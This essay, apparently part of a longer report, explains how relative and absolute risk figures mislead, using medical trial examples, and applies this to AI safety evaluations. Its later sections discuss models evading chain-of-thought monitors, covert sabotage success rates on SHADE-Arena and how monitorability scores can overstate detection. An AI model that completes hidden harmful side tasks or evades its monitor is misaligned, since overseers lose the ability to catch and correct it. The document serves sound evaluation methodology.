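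Relative figures make harms look larger too. *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports a telephone survey of 952 adults in Michigan, who were asked whether they would recommend a bone medicine to a female friend. At first, 66.8% said yes. That share fell once they learned that the medicine raised the risk of breast cancer, and it fell significantly more when the survey gave that risk in relative terms.

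A randomised survey in Geneva presented the same drug-trial result to doctors and patients in different formats. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports that the two groups were about equally easy to sway. The researchers admitted that they had expected doctors to be "more sophisticated than patients". The choice between absolute figures also affected people's judgements. When they saw the percentage who survived instead of the percentage who died, the odds that they would judge the drug favourably fell by more than half. Switching to absolute figures therefore still leaves a choice of format, because someone has to decide which outcome to count.

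The fullest summary is *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), a systematic review from Cochrane, which pools medical evidence. It covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons between formats. People found relative reductions more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who saw the absolute one. People also perceived the relative reduction as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, though this estimate is much less certain. Health professionals and consumers did not differ overall.

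Akl and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, partly because the studies measured stand-ins for the outcomes that matter and partly because their results varied. None of the comparisons measured behaviour, and a person who tells a researcher that a drug sounds worthwhile may still not take it.

The review also leaves open which format leads to better decisions. If more than half of patients refuse a treatment in one format and almost none do in another, many must be deciding against their own interests in one of the two, but we can't tell which from the refusal rates. Akl and colleagues are uncertain whether relative figures help people decide in line with their own values, and warn that these figures could mislead. But a relative figure on its own does omit the baseline, which readers need. As Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer point out, "twice the risk" could mean a rise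 from 1 to 2 in 7,000 or from 1,000 to 2,000 in 7,000.

### Benefits in one unit and harms in another

A writer can tilt a comparison without making a false statement by giving one effect as a relative change and the other as an absolute change. Suppose a drug lowers the rate of heart attacks from 10 to 5 per 1,000 patients and raises the rate of serious bleeding from 5 to 10 per 1,000. Both rates change by the same amount. But a writer who reports that the drug "halves heart attacks" and causes "5 extra bleeds per 1,000 patients" makes the benefit sound far larger than the harm.

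Critics call this mismatched framing. Sedrakyan and Shih (2007), in *Improving depiction of benefits and harms*, found it in about a third of the articles they examined in high-impact medical journals. Some who used it may have been following the habits of their field. It affects readers the same way whether or not it is deliberate, so a remedy that depends on catching bad faith would miss much of the problem.

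An AI developer could do the same with the running example by writing that reasoning multiplies the model's accuracy by 2.7 while paraphrasing lowers it by only 2 points. Both statements are correct, but a reader would need the three original scores to notice that one is a ratio and the other a difference.

Medicine's remedy is a reporting rule in CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version. For each main outcome, trial reports should give the result in each group and the estimated effect, with a measure of its precision such as a 95% confidence interval. For binary outcomes, which have only two possible values, such as died or survived, they should give both the absolute and the relative effect. Whether a model answers a question correctly is also a binary outcome, so the rule would fit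 a reliance test unchanged.

Relative and absolute effects are both worth reporting. Relative effects tend to be more stable across groups with different baseline risks, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025), which extends the checklist to a particular kind of trial. This makes them more useful to a reader whose patients differ from those in the trial. But relative effects alone can exaggerate a treatment's effect when the outcome is rare.

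Most authors don't follow the rule. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* (2020) found that only 8% of trial reports gave both relative and absolute effects with confidence intervals, and *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (2026) gives a range of 8–20% across several reviews. Authors usually omit the absolute effect. Among 875 trials published in six major journals between 2001 and 2019, 28.5% reported an absolute risk reduction, 8.7% a number needed to treat, and 0.9% a number needed to harm, according to SPS's *Characteristics and reporting of number needed to treat, number needed to harm*.

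*Current practice* suggests either enforcing the rule that reports give both absolute and relative effects, or relaxing it. Its case for relaxing the rule is reasonable, because a reader who has the event rate in each group and one of the two effects can work out the other. An AI evaluator who publishes 80%, 30% and 78% has already given readers most of the figures they need.

### When the absolute figure misleads

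An extra 15 clots per 100,000 women is a small risk for an individual woman, but across the 1.5 million women on the newer pills it comes to about 225 extra clots a year. Gigerenzer's account of the pill story can obscure this by leaving the impression that the absolute risk was the true one and the doubling a scare.

The EMA expected 20% of women with a clot to develop a disabling long-term condition and 1–2% to die, which would mean about 45 disabled women and 2 to 5 deaths a year. Spitzer and colleagues estimated death rates of 20 versus 14 per million users a year, which would mean about 9 deaths. A regulator ought to care about these harms when an equally good and safer pill is available. The problem persists in Germany, where prescribing higher-risk pills instead of lower-risk ones causes an estimated 2 to 7 additional clots per 10,000 users each year, according to the Leibniz Association's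 *Unnecessary risk*.

Whether the risk justified action depended on which action women took. If all 1.5 million had switched to an older pill, they would have avoided about 225 clots a year. Women who stopped taking the pill risked pregnancy, during which EMA puts the rate of clots at 60 per 100,000. At that rate, the 26,000 additional conceptions would have led to about 16 clots, besides the other consequences of unwanted pregnancy. The doubled risk was therefore a decent reason to change brands but a bad reason to stop taking the pill. To decide, a woman had to compare her risk with that of the alternatives, which she could not do from the relative or absolute figure alone.

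Sometimes the relative and absolute differences both look small. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* uses the example of a trial comparing two kinds of stomach-acid drug, in which 18.3% of one group and 17.5% of the other died in hospital within 90 days. The relative increase was 5%, and the estimated absolute difference was 0.93 percentage points. If that difference was real, the worse drug caused about 125 extra deaths among the 13,415 patients who received it. The confidence interval just included zero, so the difference may have been due to chance, but a difference of that size would matter.

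AI systems can have far more users than any pill. A model that evades its monitor once in 100,000 tasks looks safe per task, but would do so 1,000 times in 100 million tasks. An evaluator who reports an absolute gap should therefore also say how often the model will face the situation tested.

### From doctors to AI evaluators

The medical evidence gives evaluators little reason to think that expertise will keep them from being misled by relative figures. Gigerenzer reports a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom did not understand what a 25% reduction in deaths from breast screening means. Most of that third believed that screening would save 250 women in every 1,000, when the best estimate is about 1. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer also cite evidence that health authorities viewed screening and rehabilitation programmes much more favourably when they saw the benefits as relative reductions.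 These officials may be the closest match to the people who decide whether to release a model, since both judge evidence on behalf of others and have an organisation's support.

But none of these experiments tested people who were evaluating AI systems, and the Cochrane search ended in 2007, before models produced chains of thought. Evaluators probably work with percentages more often than doctors do, and they can usually see the raw scores, which may weaken the effect. Unlike the waiting-room patients, they also have a stake in the answer, because they work for or alongside companies that want to release their models. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

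The tendency to exaggerate may not carry over either. In medicine, relative figures usually make an effect look larger because the outcomes are rare. Accuracy on a reliance test is often well above 50%, and at that level a relative figure can look about as small as the absolute one. For example, a fall from 80% to 78% is a drop of 2 percentage points, or 2.5% in relative terms. Exaggeration is more likely with rare behaviour such as successful sabotage, where a rise from 1% to 3% can be described as a tripling.

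A developer could easily test how much the format affects its own staff. It could show reviewers past test results, randomly giving each reviewer either the relative or the absolute version, and ask whether the results should delay a release. If the answers differed by format, the developer would know that some of its release decisions had depended on how someone wrote up the numbers.

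## Choosing between absolute and relative gaps

Suppose filler tokens raise a model's accuracy from 1% to 2% on one test and from 60% to 66% on another. The first gain is larger in relative terms (100% versus 10%), but the second is larger in absolute terms (six percentage points versus one). Which gain matters more depends on the decision being made. It also helps to know how each measure changes with the baseline (the rate in the comparison condition), because a threshold that is strict at one baseline can be very loose at another.

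### Four measures

Let p₀ be the baseline success rate and p₁ the success rate in the condition being tested. Statisticians call these rates "risks" even when the outcome is good.

> risk difference = p₁ − p₀
>
> risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀
>
> odds ratio = (p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) ÷ (p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

The risk difference is an absolute gap and the risk ratio is a relative one. The odds ratio compares the number of successes per failure, so a model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. These measures give very different impressions of the same changes:

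| Change in success rate | Risk difference | Ratio of successes | Ratio of failures | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | +1 point | 2.00 | 0.99 | 2.02 |
| 60% to 66% | +6 points | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| 98% to 96% | −2 points | 0.98 | 2.00 | 0.49 |
| 80% to 78% | −2 points | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| 30% to 80% | +50 points | 2.67 | 0.29 | 9.33 |

When a model's success rate falls from 98% to 96%, it loses 2% of its successes but its failures double. The paraphrase drop in the running example is also two points, yet it raises failures by only a tenth. Anyone who uses a risk ratio therefore has to decide whether to count successes or failures. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, note that Sheps posed this question to doctors in 1958. The risk difference and the odds ratio avoid this choice, since swapping successes for failures only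 reverses the sign of the risk difference and inverts the odds ratio.

Risk ratios are also unstable at low baselines. On 1,000 questions, a rise in accuracy from 1% to 2% means going from 10 right answers to 20. If the two conditions used separate sets of questions, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 4.3, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance.

The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when successes are rare, but the two diverge as successes become common. In the running example, reasoning multiplies the odds of a right answer by 9.3, which a reader could mistake for nine times as many right answers. The odds ratio can also change when an evaluator pools groups of questions, even if it is the same in each group. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. With reasoning, the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones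 right, and without reasoning it gets 50% and 10%. The odds ratio is 9 in each half but 5.4 on the whole test, while the risk difference is 40 points in each half and overall. White, Quartagno and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials*, advise against setting margins as odds ratios because people find them hard to interpret, and that advice seems right for AI tests too.

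The fourth measure, the retained share (the fraction of the reliance gap that survives paraphrasing), is a ratio of two differences. It is the same whether the evaluator counts successes or failures, and guessing doesn't distort it. Suppose the running example used four-choice questions and the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer. Its scores of 80%, 30% and 78% would then mean it knew about 73%, 7% and 71% of the answers. Removing the guesses changes the ratio of the first two figures from 2.7 to 11 and the reliance gap from 50 points to 67, but the retained share stays at 96%.

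The retained share is meaningless when the reliance gap is very small. On the logic questions where Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, a paraphrase score of 42% would give a retained share of zero, and a score of 44% would give 200%. An evaluator who plans to use the retained share should also state the smallest reliance gap at which they will calculate it.

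### The time-horizon ratio

Ratios can also mislead when both of their parts change. Suppose a developer's old model has a time horizon of 10 hours with a chain of thought and 3 minutes without one, and the new model's horizons are 100 hours and 6 minutes. The new model can do tasks twice as long without a chain of thought, but the ratio has risen from 200 to 1,000, which makes the model seem far more dependent on its visible reasoning.

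Subtracting doesn't help, since the difference between the horizons has grown from just under 10 hours to just under 100. Both comparisons mostly reflect the horizon with a chain of thought, which is the ability that a monitor has some chance of observing. The ratio can also raise a false alarm. If a later model's horizon were only 5 hours with a chain of thought and still 3 minutes without one, the ratio would halve even though the model's silent ability had not changed.

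The ratio is still useful for measuring how much of the model's longest work requires it to write something down. For covert ability, the evaluator should set the limit on the no-CoT horizon itself. With a limit of 15 minutes, for example, the new model would pass, but it would be visibly closer to failing than the old one. The evaluator can then use the growth rate to estimate when a later model will reach the limit. If the no-CoT horizon doubled every nine months, as Greenblatt estimated for leading models, a model at 6 minutes would have a successor at 15 minutes in about a year.

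### From about 0% to 3.8%

Anthropic used both an absolute level and a change in its April update on Mythos Preview. In SHADE-Arena attempts with long chains of thought, the model completed the harmful side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for previous models. Anthropic called this a "modest but notable" change in the model's ability to control what it writes, but said success rates remained low in absolute terms.

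Both readings are right. The relative change can't be calculated precisely because the earlier rate is given only as "about 0%". If that means 0.1%, the rate rose 38-fold, but if it means 0.4%, the rise was less than tenfold. Still, a model that sometimes succeeds where earlier models almost never did is evidence about where the ability is heading. That should affect plans for the next model, such as how often to repeat the test and whether to keep relying on an argument that assumes models can't do this.

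Whether to use Mythos Preview depends on its absolute success rate. At 3.8%, the model would fail about 25 times for every success, and each failure would give the monitor a chance to catch it. This is reassuring for plans that need several successes in a row, but less so for a plan that needs only one, especially if the model could make many attempts.

Both figures need qualification. The prompts tell the model to carry out the side task, so 3.8% is how often it succeeds when told to try, not how often it would try on its own. Anthropic also thinks the test may be unrealistically hard, because the secret is in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to repeat it. However, optimising the prompt did not significantly raise the success rate, and a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse. The evidence of a trend is also mixed. On a second, private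 test that Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or slightly below Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

A developer could set thresholds for both the covert success rate and its rise between models. To use illustrative numbers, it might restrict any model whose rate exceeds 10%, and separately commit to further testing after any rise of 3 percentage points. Mythos Preview's result would then have triggered more testing but no restriction, and nobody would have had to choose between "notable" and "low" after seeing it.

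### When the baseline is lower than planned

Medical researchers have faced the problem of a shifting baseline in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is worse than the standard one by less than a set margin. Suppose researchers expect 8% of patients on the standard treatment to have a heart attack, and set an absolute margin of 3.5 points. They would accept a rate of up to 11.5% on the new treatment, about 1.4 times the standard rate. If only 3% of patients on the standard treatment actually have a heart attack, the same margin allows a rate of up to 6.5% on the new one, more than double the standard rate.

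Researchers often overestimate the event rate when they set an absolute margin. Leening and Mahmoud (2021), in *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, reviewed 59 recent cardiology trials from leading journals. Researchers had overestimated the event rate for 62% of the outcomes that had an absolute margin and a stated expected rate. In a trial of heart valves, they had expected 30.8% of patients to have complications and allowed an extra 8.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 28%. Only 9.6% of patients on the standard valve had complications, so the same margin allowed a relative increase of 89%.

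Redfors (2024), in *A Case for Using Relative Rather Than Absolute Noninferiority Margins*, points out that a trial with an absolute margin becomes more likely to succeed as events become rarer. Success ought to become harder to claim, because a low event rate makes it harder to estimate how the two treatments compare in relative terms. An absolute margin therefore gives researchers a reason to overestimate the event rate when they plan the trial. Redfors also has a good reply to the claim that absolute margins are easier to interpret, which is that researchers commonly derive them from a relative judgement, by multiplying the largest relative increase they would accept by the expected event rate.

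Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, tested how much difference this makes. They converted each trial's absolute margin into the relative margin it implied at the expected event rate, then applied that relative margin to the observed rate. In the heart-attack example, this would shrink the 3.5-point margin to 1.3 points. The result changed in 11 of 48 comparisons. Ten had been reported as non-inferior but no longer qualified, and none of the reports on these ten mentioned the problem in their conclusions. The other had originally failed but now qualified, because events were more common than expected.

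Baselines in AI tests move even more. On SHADE-Arena, the stronger monitor cut Opus 4.6's success rate from 18% to between 0% and 3%. A 5-point margin above the old rate would let the next model reach 23%, about 1.3 times the old rate. Above a new rate of 2%, the same margin would allow 7%, or 3.5 times the new rate. Ordinary accuracy tests have the same problem because failures become rarer as models improve. If paraphrasing lowers accuracy by 2 points, failures rise by a tenth for a model that scores 80% but double for one that scores 98%.

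### Margins that change with the baseline

The simplest remedy is to say in advance which measure the margin uses. White and colleagues show why with made-up data based on a trial of antibiotics. The researchers expect treatment to fail in 5% of patients and would accept any failure rate under 10%. In the data, treatment fails in 20 of 400 patients on the standard drug and 24 of 400 on the new one. The risk difference is 1 point, with a confidence interval that goes up to 4.2, so the new drug meets a 5-point margin. But the risk ratio is 1.2, with an interval that goes up to 2.14, so the drug doesn't meet the margin if it is defined as a doubling of risk. An increase from 5% to 10% fits both definitions, so a researcher who hadn't specified one in advance could choose the one that gave the result they wanted.

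Redfors would use relative margins throughout. This fixes the problem of rare events but can require much larger trials. In the antibiotic example, a trial needs 400 patients per group to test a 5-point margin and 832 to test a doubling. The extreme case in Greco and colleagues' review is a trial of genetic testing to guide drug choice. The researchers expected an event rate of 18.8% and set a margin of 2 points, but the observed rate was 5.9%, so the recalculated margin was only 0.6 points. Patients whose treatment followed the genetic test had slightly fewer events, but the upper confidence limit was 0.7 points, which still exceeded the recalculated margin. A trial designed to meet that margin would have needed about 105,000 patients instead of 2,488. It's hard to believe that doctors would want such a strict standard for a difference that small.

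Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*, propose a compromise. Instead of a single margin, researchers should specify a curve that gives the largest acceptable rate for every possible baseline. They call it a non-inferiority frontier. A fixed difference and a fixed ratio are two possible frontiers, and Quartagno and colleagues suggest a third that usually lies between them:

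> arcsin(√highest acceptable rate) − arcsin(√baseline rate) = constant

The arcsine is the inverse of the sine function. This formula has no intuitive meaning, but it keeps the trial's chance of detecting non-inferiority roughly the same whatever the baseline turns out to be. Applied to the heart-attack example, where the researchers accept a rise from 8% to 11.5%, the three rules give these limits:

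| Observed baseline | Limit with a fixed difference | Limit with the arcsine rule | Limit with a fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| 8% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 24.9% | 28.8% |

The real antibiotic trial, OVIVA, was planned with too low a baseline. Its researchers expected 5% of treatments to fail, but an interim analysis put the figure at 12.5%. Keeping the 5-point difference would have set the limit at 17.5%, which seemed too strict given the convenience of taking antibiotics by mouth. Keeping the ratio would have set it at 25%. The researchers settled on 20%, close to the 19.5% that the arcsine rule would have given.

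Researchers can also draw the curve by hand, as Quartagno, Chan and colleagues (2023) did for a trial of HIV treatment in children in *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*. The margin is 10 percentage points if the baseline is 9% or more, 8 at 5%, and 5 at 1%, with a smooth curve through those values. This lets doctors and patients discuss each point on the curve in terms they understand.

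If the margin depends on the data, researchers may adjust it to the observed baseline but never to the observed difference between treatments, since that would let them choose the result. Even adjusting it to the baseline raises the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority, because the same random variation affects both the baseline and the comparison. In simulations by Quartagno and colleagues, that chance rose from the intended 2.5% to about 4% in some cases. They could bring it back down with a stricter statistical test, but that requires a larger sample.

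AI evaluators can often avoid this drawback. Clinical researchers have to recruit patients before they can learn the baseline, but evaluators can run the baseline condition in an afternoon on questions kept apart from the main test. They can then set the margin before anyone runs the paraphrase or filler condition. A frontier is still worth writing down if a developer will repeat the test on several models, since the next model's baseline may be very different.

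### Whether relative effects carry over better

Supporters of relative measures also argue that relative effects vary less between populations. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with drugs for high blood pressure. Over five years, treatment cut the risk of stroke from 20% to 12% in patients at moderate risk, and from 1.5% to 0.9% in patients at mild risk. The risk difference was 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 points in the second, but the risk ratio was 0.6 in both. If the same held for tests of hidden reasoning, evaluators could use one relative threshold for both easy and hard questions.

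The best evidence that this pattern is general comes from Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*. They examined 64,929 meta-analyses, each pooling the results of several medical studies, and estimated the share of variation between studies that chance would not explain. That share was noticeably higher for risk differences than for the ratio measures in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and noticeably lower in only 10–15%. Zhao and colleagues offer this as supporting evidence, not proof, partly because the estimates are unreliable when studies are few or events are rare.

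Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele raise a more basic objection in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?* They argue that the usual tests may be better at detecting variation in risk differences. In one of their simulations, a treatment does nothing in one population and raises the recovery rate from 27% to 46% in another. The effect differs between the two populations on either scale, but the standard test would detect this 47% of the time with risk differences and only 35% with odds ratios. Others had cited these same rates as evidence that risk differences vary more. Zhao and colleagues' main estimate is closely related to that test, so their much larger sample doesn't answer the objection, although a second measure they tried supported the same conclusion.

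The theoretical arguments are no more decisive. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, contends that they concern a different property, whether one quantity limits the values another can take. For example, a model that scores 98% can't gain 5 points, but its odds of success can rise by any factor. This makes odds ratios convenient to model but doesn't show that they stay constant in practice.

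Colnet and colleagues argue that the risk difference is the easiest measure to carry over to a new population, provided researchers adjust for how the populations differ. The risk difference requires adjusting only for characteristics that change the size of the treatment's effect, whereas other measures generally require adjusting for everything that predicts the outcome.

Evaluators will probably learn more by thinking about how the effect comes about. Colnet and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette. One round kills a sixth of the players, whatever other risks they face, so it multiplies the survival rate by five-sixths in every group. The risk difference depends on the group. The round lowers survival by 15 percentage points if 90% would otherwise survive, and by 10 if 60% would.

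The same approach suggests when to use the retained share. Suppose a paraphraser garbles 4% of chains of thought at random, and on those questions the model does only as well as it would with no reasoning. In the running example, accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. On an easier test, where the model scores 96% with reasoning and 90% without, accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point. The paraphraser has done the same thing on both tests, and the retained share is 96% on both. But if a garbled chain always leads to a wrong answer, the model loses 4% of its successes on each test, so the ratio of successes stays constant rather than the retained share. Reading some of the chains that led to new errors would help an evaluator decide which case is closer to what happened.

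### The monitorability score

Researchers already use a relative measure to test whether a chain of thought is informative. In Guan and colleagues' intervention tests, the monitor has to detect that a hint pointing to a particular answer affected the model's answer. The model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway, and the monitor shouldn't be penalized for not flagging the hint in those cases.

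The score estimates how many of the hinted answers the hint caused. Let p₁ be the rate of hinted answers when the hint is present, and p₀ the rate when it is absent.

> caused share = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁
>
> monitorability score = share of hinted answers that the monitor flags ÷ caused share, up to a maximum of 1

The first figure in the second formula covers only runs with the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. The caused share is (60 − 20) ÷ 60, or two-thirds. If the monitor flags half of the hinted answers, its score is 0.5 ÷ 0.67 = 0.75. Guan and colleagues' full score multiplies this by a penalty for false alarms. The penalty is the square root of the product of two rates: how often the monitor correctly raises no flag when there is no hint, and how often it does so when there is a hint but the model doesn't give the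 hinted answer.

The score becomes unreliable when the hint has little effect. If the model gives the hinted answer 57% of the time without the hint and 60% with it, the caused share is 5%, so a monitor that flags just one hinted answer in 20 would get a perfect score. If the true rate without the hint were 59% instead of 57%, the caused share would be a third as large, and flagging one hinted answer in 60 would be enough.

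Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, found a further problem, which is that the score assumes the monitor flags the right cases. What an overseer wants to know is how often the monitor catches answers that the hint caused. The monitor may instead have flagged answers that the model would have given anyway. The score is therefore only an upper limit on the detection rate for caused answers, and Fu and colleagues derive a lower limit to go with it:

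> lower limit = (share flagged + caused share − 1) ÷ caused share, or 0 if this is negative

In the example with a caused share of two-thirds, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. With a caused share of 5% and one answer in 20 flagged, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the test establishes nothing about the rate. The upper and lower limits are equal if the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. Otherwise, a gap between them may remain however many runs the evaluator adds.

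This can change the conclusion of an experiment. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to describe how hints affected its reasoning. On one set of logic problems, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points and lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.22 points. These figures don't show whether the monitor had become better at catching answers the hint had caused.

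The usual safeguard is to leave out cases where the hint had no effect. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) averages the score only over questions where the hint raised the success rate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) does much the same and also discards any set of questions where the total effect is less than 5 points.

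Discarding whole sets is sensible, but selecting individual questions is risky because Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times per condition. If a model gives the hinted answer half the time with or without the hint, the hint will appear to have worked 36% of the time by chance. A good monitor will flag nothing on these questions and score zero. The 5-point rule doesn't solve the problem of small denominators either, since a 5-point effect on a 60% rate is a caused share of only 8%. A better rule would set a minimum for the caused share itself, calculated from many more runs, and require reporting both of Fu and colleagues' limits.

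### Which measure for which purpose

Epidemiologists traditionally use relative measures to judge whether one thing causes another and absolute measures to judge how much the effect matters. Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, traces both parts of this rule to a single 1959 paper and complains that people have repeated them ever since without thinking. AI evaluators also need a rule for choosing between the two, but they should be able to give a reason for each part.

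The absolute level is a better measure of what a model can do unseen than a relative gap. This level can be the model's success rate on dangerous tasks without readable reasoning, or its no-CoT time horizon. A relative gap also depends on what the model can do with readable reasoning, which can grow for unrelated reasons, as the time-horizon ratio shows.

The absolute gap is more useful for judging expected harm because it can be multiplied by the expected number of attempts. If switching off a monitor raises the rate of successful sabotage from 1% to 3% of attempts, then 10,000 attempts would produce 200 more successes. The relative gap alone, a threefold increase, is not enough to calculate that number.

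The retained share is better for comparing results across tests or models, as long as the reliance gap is large enough to divide by. A 2-point paraphrase drop leaves a retained share of 96% when reasoning contributes 50 points, but only 50% when it contributes 4.

Whether the threshold is set on the absolute or the relative gap, the evaluator should follow the CONSORT rule and report both, with the rates behind them. In the running example, the model scored 80% with its own reasoning, 30% without reasoning and 78% with a paraphrase, on 1,000 questions. Reasoning raised the score by 50 points, to 2.7 times as many right answers. Paraphrasing lowered the score by 2 points, which means 2.5% fewer right answers and 10% more wrong ones, and preserved 96% of the benefit of reasoning.

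## How clinical trials justify a non-inferiority margin

If a non-inferiority margin is too wide, drug regulators can end up approving a useless drug. To set the margin, they first estimate how much benefit the existing treatment provides, then decide how much of that benefit a new treatment may lose.

### Why some trials have no placebo

The simplest way to show that a drug works is to give it to one randomly chosen group of patients and a placebo to another. But doctors can't ethically give a placebo to people at risk of a stroke or a fatal infection when an existing drug would protect them. In those cases, researchers compare the new drug with the existing one, which they call the active control. If the new drug does better, it works. Often, though, its appeal is that it is safer or easier to take, so it only needs to work nearly as well, which researchers can test with a non-inferiority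 trial.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that a new drug is non-inferior. Suppose 16 of 20 patients recover on the old drug and 13 of 20 on the new one. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from the new drug curing 12 percentage points more patients to 42 points fewer. The trial has shown almost nothing, and an even smaller trial would be more likely to find no significant difference. At a meeting in May 2026, European regulators complained that companies' submissions confuse non-significance with the absence of an effect, according to notes from EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry.

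Researchers running a non-inferiority trial start by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least the margin. They reject that assumption only if the whole confidence interval for the drug's shortfall lies below the margin. With a 10-point margin, the trial of 40 patients fails, because the shortfall could be as large as 42 points. Not every trial follows this rule. *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* describes a 2021 trial that declared the heart drug bisoprolol non-inferior to a placebo. The margin was a fall of 1.38 on the trial's scale, but the reported interval extended to a fall of 1.67. The interval is also oddly lopsided, so it may contain a typing error.

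A trial can show that a new drug is both non-inferior to an existing drug and worse than it, for example when the margin is 5 points and the confidence interval for the shortfall runs from 1 to 3 points. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore warns in its guidance for drug companies, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), that a successful trial will only rarely show that two drugs are equivalent.

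If two drugs perform alike in a trial, it can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective", as US regulations have stated since 1985. Without a placebo group, even a very precise trial can't show which is true, so researchers need outside evidence that the old drug works, and how well.

### From past trials to a margin

The FDA's procedure starts with past trials that compared the old drug with a placebo. Researchers should normally include every relevant trial, since leaving out the disappointing ones would exaggerate the drug's effect. They pool the results to get an average effect with a 95% confidence interval.

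Researchers then take the end of the interval closest to no effect as M1, the effect they can rely on the old drug having. The FDA wants this cautious figure because a margin larger than the old drug's real effect could let a useless drug pass. For example, if researchers set M1 at 10 points and use it as the margin, but the old drug's benefit in the new trial is only 6 points, a new drug that is 8 points worse than the old one would fall within the margin despite being worse than a placebo.

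Finally, they choose M2, the largest loss of the old drug's benefit they would accept. M2 can't be larger than M1, and it is usually much smaller, because a drug that is only slightly better than a placebo is a poor substitute for one that saves lives. In trials of drugs for heart disease and stroke, M2 is usually half of M1. In antibiotic trials, where the old drug's effect tends to be large, M2 is commonly 10–15 percentage points.

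The FDA followed these steps for reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In past trials, the older drug streptokinase had lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA wanted reteplase to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the new trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

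Sometimes the past trials can't support any margin. By 1993, six large trials had tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin, but in the largest, 10.9% of patients on aspirin died, compared with 9.7% on placebo. When the FDA pooled all six, the risk of death on aspirin was 0.86 times the risk on placebo, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. The interval includes 1, the value for no effect, so there is no M1, and researchers can't use aspirin as the active control in a non-inferiority trial that measures deaths.

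### Ximelagatran against warfarin

The FDA's fullest example concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. Warfarin prevents many of these strokes, and the SPORTIF V trial tested whether a newer drug, ximelagatran, was non-inferior to it. Six earlier trials had compared warfarin with a placebo. The rates below are strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year.

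| Trial | Warfarin | Placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFASAK | 2.18 | 5.28 | 0.41 (0.19 to 0.89) |
| BAATAF | 0.62 | 2.99 | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.72) |
| EAFT | 4.14 | 13.3 | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.51) |
| CAFA | 2.95 | 4.56 | 0.65 (0.26 to 1.64) |
| SPAF I | 3.08 | 8.20 | 0.38 (0.17 to 0.84) |
| SPINAF | 1.84 | 4.97 | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.79) |

The event rate on placebo was far higher in EAFT than in the other trials, probably because all its patients had recently had a stroke or a brief warning stroke. But its risk ratio was similar to those of most other trials, which gave the FDA some confidence that warfarin's relative effect is consistent across different groups of patients.

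The pooled risk ratio was 0.361, with an interval from 0.248 to 0.527. At the cautious end, patients on warfarin have 0.527 times the risk of those on placebo. Turned around, this means that patients on a useless drug would have 1.898 times the risk of those on warfarin, and this figure is M1. The FDA wanted ximelagatran to preserve half of warfarin's effect. For a ratio, it took half on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root:

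> M1 = 1 ÷ 0.527 = 1.898
>
> M2 = √1.898 = 1.378

In SPORTIF V, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of those on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end is above M2, so the trial didn't show that ximelagatran preserves half of warfarin's effect. It is also above M1, so by this method the trial didn't show that ximelagatran works at all. The interval includes 1, so a test for a difference between the two drugs would not have found a significant one.

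If the FDA had used the average estimate of warfarin's effect instead of the cautious one, M1 would have been 1 ÷ 0.361, or 2.77, and the trial would have met it. The trial would still have missed M2, which would have been 1.66.

### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

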